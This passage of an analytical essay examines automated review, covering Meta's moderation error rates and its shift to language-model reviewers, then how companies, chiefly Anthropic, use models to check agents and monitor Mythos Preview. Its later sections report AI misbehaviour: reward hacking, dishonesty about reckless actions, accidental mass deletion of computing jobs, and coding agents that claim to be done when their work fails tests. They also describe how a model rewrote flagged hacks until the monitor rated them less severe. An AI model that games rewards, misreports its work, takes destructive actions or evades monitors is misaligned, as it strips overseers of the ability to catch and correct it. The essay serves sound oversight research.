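| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The estimate roughly tripled in 18 months. Part of the increase probably came from a change in labeling rather than in what people saw, but Meta attributed a further rise in spring 2025 to its effort to reduce mistakes. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures how much each cause contributed.

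SMEX, another digital rights group, warned that small increases could hide larger ones because Meta was detecting less. This objection is weaker than the one about mistakes, because Meta estimates prevalence from labeled samples, which don't depend on what its filters catch. A better reason for caution is that Meta relaxed some of its rules at the same time, including those on hate speech, so the estimate no longer counts views of posts that the new rules allow.

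### What counts as an error

Since late 2025 Meta has also published its precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how people label samples of removed posts. Sometimes two people label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. This is much better evidence than appeals, because a post can be sampled even if the person who posted it never complained. The estimate covers most types of enforcement but not all, and it is affected by the labelers' mistakes.

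Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put enforcement precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta still counted more than 36 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16 million on Instagram, together well over half a million a day.

Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in the last quarter of 2025 caused wrongful removals to more than double for a very brief period. Unlike a careless reviewer's mistakes, a faulty change to an automated system affects every decision the system makes.

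The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error, for each official EU language. Meta moved to half-yearly reporting in 2026 partly to match the Act's schedule. But the Act itself doesn't define how to calculate an error rate, and the figures that YouTube and Meta have published voluntarily show how much the choice matters:

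| Definition of the error rate | Platform and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | YouTube, Apr–Jun 2020 | 1.4% |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | YouTube, Apr–Jun 2020 | 50% |
| Wrong removals as a share of removals, from a sample | Facebook, Jul–Sep 2025 | just under 10% |
| Wrong removals as a share of all posts | Facebook and Instagram, Jul–Sep 2025 | under 0.1% |

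A platform that used the first definition could look seven times as accurate as Facebook while making as many mistakes. It could lower its reported error rate further by making appeals harder to file. The last definition makes almost any platform look good, because most posts are harmless and filters don't act on them. None of the four definitions counts violations that stayed up.

The Act also bars large platforms from deciding users' complaints through automation alone. A successful appeal in the EU should therefore reflect some human judgment, but users still choose whether to appeal.

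### Language models replace contracted reviewers

Platforms lost reviewers unexpectedly during the pandemic, and some have since cut them deliberately. TikTok cut moderators in Berlin and London over their unions' objections. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside firms that supply moderators and more on advanced AI. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

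By June, language models were handling half of the review requests that once went to people, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Meta aimed to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the shift to 2025. If that is right, much of the shift came before the March announcement, although Meta had disclosed in May 2025 that models were clearing some posts from reviewers' queues.

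Meta's main evidence is that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Human review is the right baseline because it is what the models would replace. If reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, a model that improved on them by Meta's percentages would remove 990 correctly and 87 wrongly, raising precision from 90% to about 92%.

That is a real but small improvement, and overall results can improve even when results for some posts get much worse. Suppose 10 of the reviewers' 100 mistakes concern posts in less common languages. If the model made 20 mistakes on those posts but cut the mistakes on all other posts from 90 to 67, its total would still fall to 87.

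*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in which Meta employees told the Guardian that the moderation models struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that wronged users now find it harder to get help. Some teams had lost half their staff. Other employees had earlier told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta disputes these criticisms and points out that users can appeal.

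These employees see cases that averages leave out, but they mostly see what goes wrong, and some have jobs at stake. The outside data are limited too. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect worse moderation, more political conflict or more people who know where to report a takedown.

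Meta's overall precision has not fallen during the handover. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. These figures are reassuring about wrongful removals on average, but Meta doesn't break them down by language or by whether a model or a person made the decision.

The strongest of Meta's other results concern fraud and sexual solicitation. Its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%. The drop in reports is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on Meta's own labels. Neither result is much evidence of how the systems handle satire or political speech, where decisions depend more on context.

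Two technical choices make the evidence harder to interpret. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions, so the models may have learned the reviewers' mistakes, and a test against similar human labels would not reveal them. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and results for one model are weak evidence about the other, as with any new version of a finder.

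Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence, which creates a further risk. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but if the measuring model misses the same violations as the enforcing model, those violations will stay up and go uncounted. People need to keep labeling part of the sample to rule this out.

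### Automated reviews of new products

Meta has also been automating the checks it makes before launching a product or feature. In *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*, Burleigh (2025) reports on internal documents about using AI to review risks to privacy and society. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, including some on youth safety, according to Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments and launch AI ad tools*. People would still handle new or complex cases, and products in the EU would get more manual oversight. WYSU (2025) links the change to pressure to move faster against competitors such as TikTok.

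Here the AI's finding is that a feature is safe enough to launch. A wrong approval can affect everyone who uses the feature, and there is no removed post for anyone to appeal. Meta's precision in removing posts doesn't show how well AI assesses features. More relevant evidence would come from having people review a random sample of the AI's approvals before launch, and from checking later whether approved features caused harm that the assessment had ruled out.

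### What independent audits would add

Platform data are useful for detecting large, sudden changes. YouTube's appeals are fairly strong evidence that removals made without human review in 2020 were less accurate than the usual mix of human and automated decisions, though the error rate can't be calculated from them. They are weaker evidence about today's language models, which handle context better than the classifiers of 2020.

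Axios' *Facebook steps up hate speech crackdown, removing 22.5 million posts in Q2* (2020) reported that Facebook was looking for an independent auditor to validate its moderation figures. The Digital Services Act now requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, but these audits examine compliance with the law, which is different from having outsiders re-judge a random sample of moderation decisions.

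Outsiders can already do part of this for posts that remain visible. Science Feedback (2026) and its partners measured the prevalence of misinformation on six platforms in four EU countries and got consistent results in two separate periods. Outsiders cannot examine removed posts without the platform's help, and misinformation doesn't always break a platform's rules.

A fuller audit would draw separate random samples of posts that models removed, left up and cleared from reviewers' queues. The auditors would label the posts without knowing what the models had decided, and report results by language and type of violation. A sample of 600 removals in a language would be enough to measure a precision of 90% to within 2.4 percentage points.

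Measuring misses would take far more work. If 0.2% of views go to violent content, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about 20 such views, and the 95% interval will run from 0.12% to 0.31%. Stratified sampling, with extra checks on posts that have middling scores, would reduce the work.

Even a perfect audit of a model's decisions wouldn't show whether people would have done better on the same posts. To find out, a platform could keep human review for a randomly chosen 1% of the posts it hands to a model, and have auditors judge both sets of decisions. Unlike YouTube in 2020, it would compare people and models during the same weeks, on the same kinds of posts and under the same rules.

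## Software and AI companies: models reviewing agents' work

An AI *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Someone who reviews an agent's work may have to check both whether the result is right and whether the agent did anything it shouldn't have along the way. Software companies now give models part of the work of checking results, and AI developers give them much of the work of checking agents' actions.

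### Teams that run agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies check their agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in use or in a pilot. Among these respondents, 74% relied on human checking, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose more than one method.

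Only 31 people answered that question, so the percentages represent 23, 16 and 13 systems. Even in a random sample of that size, the 95% interval around the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, a Berkeley summit and an online course, so the sample was not random. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

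"Human checking" also covers both experts who help test an agent during development and engineers who approve each action once it is in use, so the 74% doesn't mean that people read most of what these agents produce.

In the interviews, every team that used a model judge also kept human review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, experts review low-confidence cases, and people check a random sample of the rest. One team that works this way helps clinicians get insurance approvals. In the survey, 12 of the 16 respondents with a model judge combined it with human checking, while the other four apparently did not.

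The random sample makes this arrangement defensible because it can reveal errors in outputs the judge was confident about, but it does so slowly. Suppose a judge passes 900 confident outputs a week, 2% of them are wrong, and people check 5%. They will check 45 outputs and find about one error a week. After ten weeks they can estimate the error rate at roughly 1% to 4%, but by then about 170 wrong outputs will have gone out. Pan and colleagues don't report what share the teams sampled or how many errors they found, so the interviews are evidence of what careful teams do but not of how well it works.

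Many of these teams kept human reviewers because they had little else to check the agents' work against. Fifteen of the 20 had no formal set of test cases with known answers. A mistake by the insurance agent is discovered only later, when it results in a financial loss or a delay for a patient.

In the survey, 68% of the agents also took at most ten steps before a person intervened. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving Claude Mythos Preview tasks that lasted hours or a day, and a reviewer who sees only the end of such a task has much more to reconstruct.

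### Code changes

Code is easier to check than most agent work because a team can compile it and run tests. One team in the interviews lets an agent rewrite old code in a copy of the real system and merges the changes only after software has verified them. This is probably the strongest case for reducing human review, but Pan and colleagues don't report how many defects the checks missed.

An agent's report that it has finished is no substitute for such tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One of the models submitted work every time, but only 44% of it passed an external test. Tests that pass can also mislead if they never exercise the behaviour the change affects.

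According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. This figure measures how much agents depend on people, not how often or how well people check the agents' work. Someone can steer an agent without reading the code it writes, and a person may still have approved a change in the other 12%.

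Anthropic describes its code review in *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risk that Mythos Preview might act against its developers' intentions. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which hold most of the important code for building and running models but only some research code. A Claude model also checks each proposed change for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between its intended and actual behavior. Automatic tests check, for instance, that two machines that should not be able to communicate still can't.

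Anthropic adds that its staff know the mistakes the model often makes, so they have good reason to review its work and don't trust it blindly. That is plausible, but the experiments on automation complacency found that people can check a machine poorly even when they know it makes mistakes. Neither company's account shows how long reviewers spend on a change, how many defects they miss or how often they approve a change without reading it. Without those numbers, nobody can say what a company would lose by dropping human review of routine updates, for example.

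The benefit to the company is also uncertain. Canale shows that automating most reviews can still increase human work, because the remaining cases may take most of the time. Suppose 100 changes take 100 hours to review, and the 80 routine ones account for only 20 of those hours. A model that takes over all 80 saves at most 20 hours. If people spend 25 hours checking its verdicts, repairing its mistakes and maintaining it, the company spends at least five more hours than before.

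A model reviewer also needs the power to stop a change. A team could measure its reviewer's accuracy carefully and still get no protection if developers can merge what it rejects. Jarmak distinguishes reviews that only record a rejection from those that block the next step. Jarmak also recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and permanently reserving some approvals for people.

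### Models that watch other models

Checking for misconduct is harder than checking code, because the agent's output may look good. In its April update, Anthropic explains how it uses Claude models to look for misconduct, both in training and in everyday use.

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and an automated grader rewards the good attempts. The model may learn to *reward hack*, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, so a monitor reads the attempts. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitor on realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90% of them often enough for them to count as a severe problem. One hack it did not reliably detect was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader had accepted it. The danger of using two similar checkers is that the second may miss the same errors as the first, as tended to happen in this case.

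Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite the detected examples to look more innocent. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated every tested hack as severe. When the model could revise repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning, the monitor rated about 40% below severe. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That is fair as long as Anthropic keeps the monitor out of training, since there is evidence that training can teach models to please a grader.

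For everyday use inside the company, two monitors based on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, read agents' records after the agents have acted. The first reads the agent's reasoning and response, and the second also reads the request. The first covers every exchange with extended reasoning from the most common agent tools. The second directly samples a quarter of the exchanges from those tools in which the agent takes an action, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A further stage filters the alerts, and researchers read about 50 agent records a week.

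The filtering matters because serious misconduct is so rare. Anthropic's monitors found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, or 2 in a million. Suppose that is the true rate and that the monitor catches 90% of such cases. The fuller monitor flags about 1% of traffic, and the next stage removes 95% of its flags. If that stage keeps four in five of the real cases, a million records will shrink like this:

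| | Records | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1.8 |
| Left after filtering | 500 | 1.4 |

A researcher would have to read about 350 of the remaining records to find one real case, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An extra summarising step reduces the reading further, but a model can also leave out a real case at that step.

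### How Anthropic tested the monitors

Anthropic tested its monitors mostly on misconduct that it had staged or already knew about:

| What the monitors had to catch | Result |
|---|---|
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 |
| Invented reasoning by a misaligned model | 72% |
| Real records of reckless or risky behaviour | 5 of 7 |
| Attack strategies devised by an outside tester | about three-quarters |
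| The tester's best strategy | almost never |
| Staged records hidden in a day's traffic, after filtering | 4 of 5 |

The outside tester, from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of the weaknesses the tester found. It considers them all less severe than ones it already knew about, and thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit those known weaknesses without being told about them.

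Only the last row tests what reaches a person, and it covers five cases. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many real cases the new ones discard, so even that result may no longer apply.

The system alerted researchers to several of Mythos Preview's most dangerous actions and to instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. This is a strong argument for model monitors, since people could never have read as much as the monitor did. But Mythos Preview also twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither got through the filter. Anthropic thinks this is because the filter focuses on the most serious kinds of risk.

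### What people read for themselves

Anthropic's researchers also spent tens of hours reading records from training and from *automated behaviour audits*, in which one model tests another in invented situations and a judge model scores its conduct. They found a substantial minority of the records through random sampling, keyword searches or other methods that did not depend on the judge's scores. Anthropic does not give an agreement rate, but it reports that the researchers did not see many important misses and found nothing to suggest that a judge had tampered with scores.

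Like an elusion sample, records chosen independently of the judge can expose its misses, but there can't have been many such records. At five minutes each, 40 hours would cover 480 records. If a third of those were chosen at random and contained no misses, the rule of three would exclude only miss rates above about 2% of records. A random sample would need about 1.5 million responses to have a 95% chance of including at least one case of something that occurs in 2 responses per million.

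The figure of 2 in a million comes from the monitors themselves. If they miss half of such cases, the true rate is twice as high, and people could not feasibly read enough to detect the difference.

Staged misconduct avoids this problem because the researchers know what the audit should find. Four times, Anthropic has trained models to misbehave and then tried to detect them with its audits. In an early exercise, human investigators found the hidden fault. In another, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three bad models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The most recent audit failed because the model introduced bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file, and the audit never recreated those conditions. The usage monitors did detect the model's bad behaviour, which is a good reason to have more than one kind of check.

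Like the fake weapons in airport baggage, these exercises measure only how well the checks find faults that somebody thought to plant.

### Faults with no later diagnosis

A model's quiet underperformance on safety research, unlike a missed cancer or a bad code change, might never leave a trace that anyone would recognise. Most of the monitors' verdicts will therefore never be proved right or wrong by a later outcome.

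Even when staff can see the damage, they may not be able to tell what happened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's later report, describes another deletion of computing jobs, this time by an agent whose traffic wasn't monitored. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

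A lack of alerts can also mean that a monitor has stopped working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one setting disabled both the automatic filters on contractors' conversations and the logging of what they would have flagged. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic later ran a model over the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. A daily test with a known violation would have exposed the fault within a day.

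A monitor may also share the flaw it is looking for. Anthropic used Claude models to grade, monitor and score Mythos Preview, so a hidden flaw common to Claude models could make them overlook each other's misconduct. The company tested this with scenarios that might lead a Claude monitor to ignore bad behaviour by a copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But it ran only a few of these scenarios, they were probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading. Grading by another developer's model, or by people who read the same records without seeing the scores, would have made the result more convincing.

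Anthropic's best counterargument is that monitors don't need to catch every incident. If a model chose at random when to misbehave, then even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attempt, it would make either none or at least two about 63% of the time, given many opportunities. Repeated attempts give the monitor repeated chances. One that catches 60% of incidents independently has a 99% chance of catching at least one of five:

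1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the monitor catches or misses each incident independently. If all five incidents are of a kind the monitor can't recognise, it will miss them all. The argument also doesn't cover cases where a single act does irreversible harm. Anthropic accepts part of this and limits its claim to damage it can recover from, excluding subtle underperformance on research.

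Monitoring may also be getting harder. Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that agents write down, so Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise that text in training. But a technical error gave the grading code access to it in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and the effects are unknown. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening.

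### METR's reviews

In *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of an outside test rather than its own monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with the usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed, and the agents acted against real targets in ten runs. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

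Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

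Anthropic's position is closer to this than it may sound. The first of the eight claims in its August argument is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, which is also a claim about limited capability. But such an argument stops holding as models improve. It can justify using today's models under today's monitoring, but it doesn't support having people read fewer records of a more capable model. In April, Anthropic wrote that the errors it had found in its training and monitoring reflected a standard that would not be good enough for more capable models.

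METR's review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. The changes it prompted were minor and did not affect the conclusions. The company does not appear to have replied publicly to the criticism, although it had already announced wider access for outside evaluators.

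In earlier reviews, METR had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticized the support for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. The review based its agreement partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is good evidence against frequent, obvious harm but poor evidence against rare or hidden harm. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of models automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR again agreed with the conclusion. A record of only the final verdicts would show complete agreement between Anthropic and METR and leave out METR's repeated objections to Anthropic's reasoning.

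METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more access to internal data. It again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but it disagreed on one substantive point, finding it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic did this to avoid helping competitors, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it.
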